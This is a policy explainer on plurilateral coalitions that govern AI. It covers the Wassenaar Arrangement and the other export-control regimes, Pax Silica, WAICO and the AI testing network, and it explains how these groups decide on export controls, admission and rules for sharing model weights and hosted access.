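# Plurilateral coalitions for setting AI standards and model-sharing rules

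## What is a plurilateral coalition, and what can it decide about AI?

A plurilateral coalition is a group of more than two states, but not all states, that coordinates policy on one subject. Governments have long used such coalitions to control trade in weapons and in dual-use technology, which means goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. In the 2020s they have also formed coalitions on artificial intelligence (AI). Some compare methods of testing AI models, and others try to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Governments have also begun to argue over which allies may use the most capable models.

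A plurilateral coalition differs from several similar arrangements. A bilateral deal needs the agreement of only two governments. A universal organisation is open to every state. All 193 United Nations member states had a seat at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A treaty body administers a treaty that binds its parties under international law. The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers exports of conventional weapons, had 118 parties in August 2026, according to *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (The Brussels Times, 2026). An industry pact is a promise among companies for which no government is responsible.

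Real groupings often mix these forms. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean calls Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, "plurilateral", but also describes a hub and spokes, with one common declaration and separate agreements between Washington and individual partners. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. It is the size of a plurilateral group, but its founders want a standing organisation with a seat in Shanghai. Officials also use "multilateral" for almost any group with more than two members. For example, Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, applied the word to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that 33 states founded.

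### What "informal" means in law

Most coalitions that deal with AI are informal groups based on political commitments rather than a treaty, so they affect companies and citizens only through each member's national law. States that join a treaty intend to create obligations under international law, and breaking those obligations is a legal wrong. A state that breaks a political commitment may lose trust or favours, but it has not broken the law. Lawyers classify a document by whether the governments intended to bind themselves, whatever its title, and the verbs are usually good evidence of that intent.

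Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2025), called the Pax Silica Declaration non-binding two days after signing it, and the wording supports this. In the text reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the seven founding governments "encourage", "seek", "intend" and "endeavor", and the word "shall" does not appear. On protecting sensitive technologies, they promise only to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies", without setting a common rule.

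In June 2026 the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the EU, according to *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The signature created no new duties for European exporters. In September the Commission added some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to the EU's control list, a technical list of items whose export needs a government licence. The changes bring the list into line with what three informal groups decided in 2025, and with further commitments that EU states accepted within one of them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The groups' decisions had no legal force of their own. Exporters of a listed chip need authorisation because the EU's Dual Use Regulation requires it.

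The three groups are among the four export-control regimes, which coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use technology. According to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace-research institute, the Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) in 1985, the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 and the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. All four decide by consensus, so any member can veto a decision.

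States have a binding legal obligation to regulate this trade, which Bromley and Maletta trace to the Geneva Conventions and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, among other sources. But states keep the right to determine the content of their own controls. International law leaves open much of what goes on the control list, and the regimes settle this by political agreement. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes members as "obligated" to maintain rigorous national control systems, but this is a condition of membership that no court enforces.

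A government that carries out a policy through its own law can also withdraw it alone. In May 2025 the United States rescinded its AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation that would have set the terms for exporting advanced AI chips country by country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a reversal of that approach, because it offers partners the prospect of access and has so far attached no licensing requirement. Funding also depends on domestic decisions. In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund and would work with Congress on the allocation. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from the records how much of the $250 million, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

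### Standards, exports and access

Coalitions on AI coordinate technical standards, export controls and access to models. The three tasks need different members and incentives, so success with one is weak evidence that a coalition can succeed with the others.

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how something is built, measured, tested or managed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test AI models, does early work towards such standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the network has issued a list of key practices for automated evaluations and the questions its members still consider open. A list like that could be developed into a standard. Members lose nothing if outsiders copy it, and they benefit because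 test results from more places become comparable.

Export controls, by contrast, give suppliers an incentive to stay outside the agreement. A single outside supplier can undo the agreement by selling the same item, and the members then lose the sale as well as the control. This is a form of leakage, in which controlled technology or an equivalent reaches those the controls are meant to exclude. Governments relax controls for friendly countries through a licence exception, a standing permission to export a listed item to certain countries or users without an individual licence.

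Access to models is the newest of the three subjects and the least settled. A trusted partner is a state or organisation cleared to use a model that is closed to others. The Pax Silica founders wrote that they would try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of technological advances behind the AI economy, and their list of areas for partnership includes frontier foundation models. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked the United States outright to share its cutting-edge AI, as SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reported. Such access is a club benefit, an advantage that members enjoy and can deny to outsiders. It is awkward for a government to promise this access to an ally because companies own the leading models.

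### Weights, and ways of using a model without them

A rule about "sharing a model" is too vague to apply unless it specifies what is being shared. The core of a trained AI model is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's consent or knowledge. Because weights are stored as a file, they can be copied without removing the original, and no inspector can confirm that a recipient has deleted every copy. A rule about weights therefore has to take effect before the transfer, through secure storage and, where the law provides for it, a licence.

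Hosted access means using a model over a network while the developer keeps the weights. The developer's computers run the model and send back only the answer. The developer can check who the customer is, watch for misuse, limit the volume of use and close the account. Rules for hosted access therefore cover who may have an account, from which country and for what purpose. Hosted access appeals to a coalition because a partner that is no longer trusted can be cut off the same day, whereas a partner that has received the weights keeps them.

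Governments also get evaluation access, which lets a government institute test a model, often before release. The institute may need more than a paying customer gets, such as a version without the usual refusals, and may learn things that the developer wants to keep secret. The natural way to arrange this access is an agreement that covers confidentiality, duration and the use of results. Tanner and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

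They also describe a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary framework for giving the federal government up to 30 days with a model before release. The order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing, and the only stated purpose of the 30 days is to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Early access for officials is therefore not always for testing. An arrangement between one developer and one national institute also does not entitle allied states' institutes to anything. Those institutes need their own agreements, or a promise from the first institute to share its findings.

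An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once they are published, the developer cannot vet users or close their accounts, so a coalition cannot limit who has access to the model. A rule can affect only the decision to publish, and only if the developer is in a country that has such a rule. The coalition's institutes can still study the model, test it and warn about it without anyone's permission.

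### The main groups in December 2026

| Group | Since | Approximate size | Subject | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology | Informal group; members apply its lists through national or EU law |
| G7 | 1975 | 7 states, plus the EU | Economic and security policy in general; AI is one item | Informal group; political declarations |
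| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 2024 | 9 states, plus the EU | Methods for testing AI models | Cooperation among institutes; no power to make law |
| Pax Silica | 2025 | About 25 signatories | Supply chains for AI, chips and minerals | Non-binding declaration |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 2026 | 6 states and 10 companies | Outside testing and alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary pledge |

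The Wassenaar figure comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), which lists the participants by name. They were reviewing membership applications in December 2025 and will hold their next plenary in December 2026. The British AI Security Institute (2026) listed ten members of the testing network in mid-2026, including Kenya. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain became its coordinator at a 2025 meeting in San Diego, after which the network took its present name.

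Pax Silica's membership is harder to count. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* gives 25 signatories by August 2026. Tanner and colleagues count 24 after the June summit, including the EU but excluding Taiwan because it endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. An accompanying statement on AI opportunity has 35 signatory countries, while only ten governments signed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which proposes five working groups. It is therefore safer to specify which text a government has signed than to call it a member.

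The Paris Call is the only entry that both companies and states signed. According to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026), the signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign.

### Why governments choose small groups

The usual argument for plurilateral coalitions is speed. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI changes too quickly and unpredictably for one central body, and that many overlapping groups can adapt sooner. The paper disagrees with António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had both called for a regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

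The record since then partly supports them. The UN dialogue needed six months of consultations and drew more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session, and its present mandate covers only one more. Pax Silica went from seven signatories to about two dozen in roughly the same time. But a government can sign a non-binding declaration quickly because it gives up so little. The export-control regimes are small groups too, and SIPRI finds that their members often take a long time to agree on additions to the control lists, even when nobody uses a veto. Much of the speed probably comes from how little the signatories commit to, and rather less from how few of them there are.

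A shared view of threats is a better reason. Kerry and colleagues expected economic and security allies to cooperate most deeply, and broader forums to be limited to narrower common ground. The UN consultations modestly support this, since governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other participants put safety first. The Pax Silica partners find it easier to agree. Their November declaration does not name China, but it deals with economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) described it in the context of competition with China.

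Members of a small group may not share an adversary, though. Wassenaar's 42 participants include both Russia and Ukraine, and Russia has used the consensus rule to keep new items off the lists. Other members have responded by adopting the same controls on those items nationally, a practice known as "Wassenaar minus one".

A small group can also be sufficient where supply is concentrated. If a few states host every maker of some item, an agreement among them governs the world's supply, and more members would only add vetoes. AI comes close to this in some areas. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel reported in 2026 that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. On those numbers, a coalition built around the United States would cover most of this computing power but leave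 out China, the second-largest holder.

A small group's rules don't bind the countries outside it. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s, but its applications to the other three regimes stalled, and its national export controls now reach far beyond the lists that the regimes' members agree. Some outsiders follow a group's rules voluntarily, for as long as it suits them. SIPRI notes that many non-members use the regimes' lists as the main reference for their own controls. One country staying out can matter more for AI than for machine tools, because a developer there that publishes the weights of a comparable model makes it available to every country, including the coalition's members.

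## How does an informal export-control group reach and carry out a decision?

An informal export-control group agrees on what its members should control, and each member then decides alone which exports to allow. The four export-control regimes all work this way, although each arose from a different fear.

India's nuclear test in 1974 prompted supplier states to meet in London and form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An older body, the Zangger Committee, had already listed equipment that members would export only under international safeguards. But according to *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014), the United States doubted that the list was complete, and France took no part in the committee because it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new group's lists also covered dual-use items and technology.

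The Australia Group grew out of the Iran–Iraq war. According to the Australia Group (2007), Iraq was diverting ordinary trade in chemicals to make weapons, and the founders wanted to stop such buyers from exploiting differences between national controls. They expected to disband once a chemical weapons treaty took effect, but the group continued past that date and also took on biological weapons.

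The G7 states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to limit the spread of missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. It now has 35 members (MTCR, 2017).

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the Western export committee of the Cold War, and has a vaguer purpose. Its members try to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and the dual-use technology behind them, whereas the other three regimes each try to stop a kind of weapon from spreading. Wassenaar's members sell conventional arms lawfully and often disagree about which buyers are dangerous. Wassenaar is also the busiest of the four regimes. Evans counted roughly 60 proposed list changes in an average year, compared with a dozen or fewer in the Australia Group and the MTCR. Both features make Wassenaar the closest precedent for a coalition on AI, which is mostly a commercial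 technology and changes quickly.

### From a draft entry to a licence

Only a member state can submit a proposal to change the control list, but the idea can come from almost anyone. A licensing officer may notice that exporters misread an entry, a defence ministry may find that a new technology is missing, or a company may complain that it needs a licence to export something its foreign rivals sell freely.

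Evans sets out the procedure as it stood in 2014. The proposing state fills in a form with thirteen sections, including the current text, the proposed text and a technical justification. In 2007, for example, a proposal on fibre lasers argued that they had become light, small and efficient enough for a portable weapon that dazzles people hundreds of metres away. The state must also address the agreed criteria for dual-use items:

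- whether the item is a major or key element of military capabilities
- whether countries outside the group can supply it
- whether governments can in practice control its export
- whether another regime already controls it
- whether the drafters can specify it clearly and objectively

The last criterion affects how entries are worded. Wassenaar's drafting guidelines advise against defining a dual-use item by its intended purpose. Entries therefore specify measurable characteristics and thresholds, so a laser above the threshold needs a licence even if the buyer wants it to cut steel.

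A state uploads its proposal to a secure system in early March, and other governments work out their positions before the Experts Group first meets. The group does most of the negotiating, usually in two formal sessions of about two weeks each, with an informal one between them. It sets up technical working groups for the harder proposals. Members may submit counter-proposals. A poll at the end of the first session shows where each state stands. Over the summer, governments bargain in pairs and small groups over which parameters to use and where to set them. Influence is uneven at this stage. The United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more delegates, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent any. Company engineers may attend, but only as part of a state's delegation and usually only while the experts discuss their technology.

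If the experts agree in the autumn, the text goes to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, normally held over two days in December. Most of the officials there have not taken direct part in the technical talks, so the experts try to settle political objections beforehand. That way, no government has to explain in the plenary why it is blocking a text. A proposal that fails to win agreement can return the following year, but by an unwritten rule it must be withdrawn after three years and start again in a new form. Proposals can also fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. Even before Russia began blocking new entries, several states had vetoed every list change in a given year to make a point about another issue.

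A change adopted by the plenary does not alter exporters' duties until members implement it nationally. A country whose law refers directly to the Wassenaar lists can apply a change at once. Others need almost a year to translate it and fit it into a differently organised national list. Britain's dual-use lists derive from the regimes, and an exporter there needs a licence from HM Government for anything on them. The United States amends its regulations by publishing a rule. For example, *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added automated peptide synthesisers and the toxin neosaxitoxin, among other items. Once a country has updated its controls, a national licensing officer decides whether a particular product matches the entry and whether the sale may go ahead.

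A member can also agree to a control in Vienna and then struggle to apply it. In December 2013 the plenary agreed to control certain surveillance tools and systems that monitor internet traffic. According to NTI, the United States did not publish a proposal to implement the decision until May 2015, and in March 2016 it acknowledged that members needed to renegotiate the text.

The process takes at least a year from proposal to enforcement, and often much longer. For computers in the 1990s it took about two years, and according to Evans, computer performance was likely to double in that time. Members therefore had to guess how far ahead to set the threshold. They had also inherited a measure called composite theoretical performance, which COCOM had invented for export controls. No company used it, so manufacturers had to take new measurements to learn whether they needed a licence.

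The other regimes use lighter procedures. The Australia Group has no standard process for proposals and calls in experts as needed. In the Missile Technology Control Regime, the chair of the technical meeting asks each member whether it supports a proposal, has a reservation or needs more time to study it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group left much of its oldest list unchanged from the 1970s until a 2010–2013 review, in which members considered about 120 proposals and approved 54.

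### What the chair and the secretariat can do

Wassenaar's plenary chair passes to a different member each year, and South Korea holds it in 2026. The Experts Group needs more continuity because its chair must follow technical arguments as well as manage diplomats, so members informally ask the chair to stay for two years. The Netherlands kept that post for 2026, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

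The secretariat is a small staff in Vienna, where most meetings take place. For each new proposal, it compiles earlier changes to the same part of the list and the reasons for them, which is useful because delegates change over time. The other regimes have no equivalent office. Australia provides secretarial services for the Australia Group, the French foreign ministry circulates the MTCR's papers, and Japan's mission in Vienna circulates the Nuclear Suppliers Group's.

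The Wassenaar Arrangement's chair and secretariat cannot add an item to the control list over a member's objection, grant or refuse a licence, or compel a member to report its exports. Under its founding document, the Initial Elements, the decision on each transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State" (*Basic Documents*, 2015). COCOM had more authority, because a member that wanted to export a listed item needed the committee's approval as well as its own.

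A group can save time by using a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Every member keeps its veto but has to use it openly and on time. Wassenaar's members made a small amendment to the Initial Elements this way in 2004. Larger changes still depend on meetings. When the pandemic forced members to cancel all their meetings in 2020, the 2019 control lists stayed in force.

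### Information exchange and denial notices

Members learn about one another's decisions through confidential reports. Every six months they exchange figures on deliveries of major weapons to countries outside the group. They also share more general information, such as which companies act as fronts for a weapons programme and what technology the programme still lacks.

For dual-use technology, the main instrument is the denial notice, a report that a government has refused an export licence. Its level of detail depends on the item. Wassenaar's dual-use list has two stricter sublists, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. A member that refuses a licence for an item on either should notify the others individually, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The notice identifies the item and quantity, the buyer, any intermediaries, the stated use and the reason for refusal,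 so that a licensing officer elsewhere can recognise the same buyer trying a second supplier.

For the rest of the dual-use list, members report refusals only twice a year and in aggregate. These reports give the destination country, the item and the reason, but need not name the buyer. An officer who receives one learns that another government is worried about a type of sale to a country, but this is much less help in stopping a particular order.

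### When one member sells what another has refused

Undercutting means approving a sale that another member has turned down. Suppose one government refuses to license a sensitive sensor for a foreign company, and the company then orders the same sensor from a supplier in a second member state. The second government would undercut the first if it approved the sale.

Under Wassenaar's rules, the second government may approve a sale that the first has refused. If the refusal was within the past three years and the transaction is essentially identical, the second government must tell all members within 60 days of its approval, by which time the sensor may already have shipped. This requirement applies only to items on the two sensitive lists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US research organisation, therefore says Wassenaar lacks a "no undercut" rule.

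Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), when one member has refused to license an export, other members must consult it before licensing an essentially identical one, unless the refusal has expired or been withdrawn. "Essentially identical" means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same consignee. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR have similar policies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs*.

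Consultation lets the first government explain its suspicions, and perhaps share intelligence, before the goods leave, but it does not give that government a veto. The second government must also justify its choice in advance. The no-undercut policies do not cover refusals under "catch-all" controls, which most governments can use to stop an unlisted item if they suspect that the buyer wants it for a weapon. The US agency adds that many countries take these refusals into account anyway.

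Wassenaar's rule is probably weaker because its members agree on less. Members of the chemical and nuclear groups all think the forbidden end use is wrong, so when one of them gives a warning, the others take it seriously. A Wassenaar member may refuse to sell a radar because of an alliance or regional rivalry that another member does not share. Outsiders cannot tell how often one member makes a sale that another has refused, because the notices of refusal are confidential.

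### Why countries outside the group copy its lists

States need a list to meet their legal duty to control this trade, and many lack the expertise to write one. The regimes publish their lists, and the MTCR's website also has an illustrated handbook, produced by the US government, that explains what the listed equipment looks like and who makes it. Adopting one of these lists also helps a country's exporters, because their customers and suppliers abroad already use the same definitions.

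According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a country can formally commit to the Australia Group's guidelines and lists without joining, by notifying the chair, and does not need the members' approval. The MTCR also lets countries follow its guidelines without joining, and some have done so. Wassenaar briefs non-members on changes to its lists and counts use of the lists in an applicant's favour. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, calls that group's guidelines and lists de facto international standards.

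A regime's definitions reach well beyond its membership because other countries copy its control list, but those countries don't share in the members' cooperation. The Australia Group's document lets any government adopt the main guidelines but applies the no-undercut policy only to participants. A country that has copied the list may require a licence for a listed fermenter and then grant it, unaware that a member has refused the same buyer. It also has no vote on the next revision of the list.

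### The case for national discretion, and against it

Wassenaar was possible because it let each member make its own export licensing decisions. Its founders included most of COCOM's old members and several of the countries COCOM had worked against, and many of those old members wanted to end American dominance over their exports. Even with this discretion, the first plenary in April 1996 broke up without full agreement and resumed only in July. Russia and Ukraine joined with a footnote to the Initial Elements saying that they treat the dual-use list as a reference list for selecting goods. France had a similar reservation until 2009.

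Because members have discretion, the same control-list entry can have different effects in different countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* states that implementation varies from country to country, and NTI argues that discretion allows these differences to grow. A buyer refused in one member state can look for another that is less strict. The Australia Group's founders set out to remove this weakness, but a common list only partly does so.

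Discretion over individual licences seems worth its drawbacks, because governments would not have joined without it and consultation can limit the damage. Discretion over whether and when to apply an agreed entry is harder to defend. It puts exporters in countries that act promptly at a disadvantage and lets buyers turn to countries that have not yet applied the entry. A coalition could let members keep discretion over licences and still set a common date for putting new entries into national law.

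### What an AI coalition could borrow

Much of the procedure would suit a group that agrees on methods for testing AI models as well as one that controls exports. This includes a standard proposal form, a technical stage before the political one and a time limit on stalled proposals. Wassenaar's validity notes, which make a particular entry expire unless members renew it, would also suit such a group. Wassenaar uses them rarely, for text that members had to adopt before they fully understood its effects, but an AI group would usually have to adopt text that way.

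Denial notices would work for AI chips with little change, because a chip is a physical product with a specification, a consignee and, where the law requires one, a licence application that a government can refuse. Model weights are harder because they can be sent abroad electronically, without a customs check. But Wassenaar's members recognised in 2001 that controlled technology poses a risk however it is transferred, and in 2006 they adopted guidance on electronic transfers. Sending weights abroad could count as an export by the same reasoning.

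Hosted access fits least well, because the weights never leave the developer. Unless national law requires a licence for this service, there is no government denial to report. The developer that turns a customer away may be the only party that knows. To prevent undercutting, a coalition would need developers to report refused customers to their governments or to one another, and would have to settle what they may lawfully share. The "same consignee" test would also be weaker, since opening an account under another name is easier than setting up a front company to import machinery.

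Unlike exported goods, however, hosted access can be withdrawn. Evans points out that a completed export cannot be undone, so a warning that arrives afterwards is of little use. A developer could still close a customer's account after Wassenaar's late notice, though this would not recover what the customer had already learned from the model. For weights, only consultation before the transfer would help.

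## Who may join, who can be kept out, and what does exclusion cost?

Admission matters more in a small group than in a universal one, because a new member may gain a veto, access to confidential reports or a share of the benefits. The export-control regimes set criteria for applicants and require every existing member to agree. Pax Silica has no such procedure, and governments join by signing a declaration at the invitation of the United States.

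### Admission by consensus

Under Wassenaar's Initial Elements, members consider an applicant's non-proliferation record and whether it makes or exports arms or dual-use equipment, already uses the group's control lists, and has effective export controls. A country that meets these criteria is eligible but has no right to join, and a member that objects does not have to explain why publicly.

India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018, but China, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, blocked India's May 2016 application to that group. China's stated reason is that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a factor members consider when judging applicants. Some other members shared this concern, so rivalry between China and India may not fully explain why India was kept out.

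Staying outside has hurt India less than one might expect. In 2008 the group's members, including China, exempted India from their rule against nuclear exports to countries that do not accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India can therefore buy reactors and fuel from members without joining, but it has no say over the lists or later applicants. The say over applicants matters because Pakistan applied in the same month as India, and India could veto Pakistan if it entered first.

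Other vetoes have had little to do with export controls. Italy reportedly held up India's application to the missile regime in 2015 because of a dispute over two Italian marines India had detained. Russia has blocked Montenegro, which joined NATO in 2017 and is not a major arms exporter. Türkiye keeps Cyprus out of Wassenaar. Cypriot exporters must follow Wassenaar's dual-use list anyway, because EU law applies it in every member state, so the veto deprives Cyprus of a vote and of denial notices but barely changes which exports it controls.

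### Why a hostile member keeps its seat

Wassenaar has no rule for expelling a member. Removing one would require consensus, like any other decision, so the member concerned could veto it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other participants could refuse to cooperate with Russia but could not expel it. The Council of Europe, a treaty organisation whose statute allows expulsion, removed Russia within a month of the invasion.

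A group can solve this problem without a treaty. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe also worked by consensus and on political commitments. In January 1992 its members agreed that they could act without the consent of a state that had grossly violated those commitments, and they suspended Yugoslavia that summer. But adopting such a rule also takes consensus, and governments will probably accept it only while none expects to be its target. The founders of a new AI coalition should therefore include it from the start.

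Members of an old group that lacks the rule can still leave and start a new group. They would have to rebuild the lists, the secretariat and the following among non-members, and would lose any restraint the old group still places on the state they wanted to get away from.

If a member blocks a useful country from joining, that country can still follow the group's rules from outside, which partly solves the problem. India committed to following the nuclear and missile guidelines years before it belonged to any regime, which gave it a record to point to when it applied. The members also benefited, because another supplier applied their controls without gaining a veto over them.

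### How Pax Silica grew

According to Australia's Department of Industry, seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, attended as guests, as NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reported. An early critique, ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, called the choice of partners "a bit haphazard" and raised concerns that Canada, Taiwan, the EU and India had not signed.

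India signed in February 2026, while hosting the AI Impact Summit. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the timing to the initiative's purpose, which it believes was always more about AI than semiconductors. At the same summit, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and offered allies American technology as a route to "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

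Pax Silica's largest expansion came with its second summit, in Washington in June. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the initiative, announced there that the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined. He expected Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama to sign the same week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named ten new countries that week. Italy joined in July, and ITIF counted 25 signatories in August.

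The European Commission presented its signature as a way to strengthen silicon supply chains and open opportunities for European business. Germany, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands also signed in their own names, so the EU evidently did not sign in place of its member states. The Dutch signature may matter most to a coalition on chips, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

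Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a supply-chain coalition can hardly do without it, but few governments recognise it as a state. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement instead of signing them, which probably spares the signatories from taking a position on its status.

The Pax Silica declaration has no clause on admission, voting, withdrawal or expulsion. Helberg told IANS that the coalition would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. At the June summit he called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Nothing in the text lets a signatory block an applicant, as Türkiye has blocked Cyprus elsewhere. The drawback is that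 a country's place depends largely on the US government, which has published no criteria and can change its mind.

Bean defends the initiative but reports that critics still find its membership inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are not members. Supporters can answer that the number of members is a poor measure of success. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* calls the initiative "an enabling framework" and urges Australia to negotiate purchase and co-investment agreements under it.

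### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, the United States also gathered 35 signatures for the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. Governments can sign it without having signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and it covers how governments should treat AI as well as who supplies the hardware.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* gives the full text, which has three priorities:

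- **Regulation.** The signatories support policies that promote innovation and investment, and they aim for "a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI.
- **Supply chains.** They plan joint research on energy infrastructure, critical minerals, skilled workforces and semiconductors. They will also explore exporting "our AI stack", meaning the layers of technology from chips to applications, to partner countries together.
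- **Private industry.** They want venture capital to flow across borders, companies to build data centres together, and more access to computing power. They intend to advance trusted AI models, both open and closed.

The statement's wording is weaker than MLex's summary, which describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. It uses the verbs "support", "aim" and "seek", and a country with a demanding AI law could sign without repealing any of that law. The statement also contains no promise about safety testing or limits on dangerous capabilities. Helberg said governments should not look at AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

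Governments that sign only the AI Opportunity Statement get less than Pax Silica's members do. Members have access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, while the statement's other signatories have agreed symbolically on a common purpose, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The two documents create two levels of participation, so the United States can bring countries in gradually. But neither document explains what a country that has signed only the statement must do to join Pax Silica. The statement uses the word "trusted" six times, to describe partnerships, ecosystems and models among other things, without defining it.

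### China's open invitation

China proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, five months before the Washington declaration that launched Pax Silica. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said at the time that WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

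The 29 states that signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more governments signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37, so WAICO attracted more governments in a month than Pax Silica had in eight months.

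The two bodies also differ in legal form. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization" set up by a formal agreement. But a treaty can create an organisation without imposing many obligations on its members, and WAICO's published aims are broad. Its functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states. None of these obviously conflicts with securing mineral supplies, but the two sides could come into conflict if they adopted different standards.

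China presents this openness as a matter of principle. In China Daily, a speaker named Zhou said that China had "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models". But joining WAICO does not guarantee access to Chinese technology. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, even as President Xi Jinping promoted Chinese open-weight models abroad. If Beijing imposes such limits, they may apply to WAICO members too.

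### Kazakhstan and the unsent letter

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Zhaslan Madiyev, its minister for AI, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 (Haidar, 2026, *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

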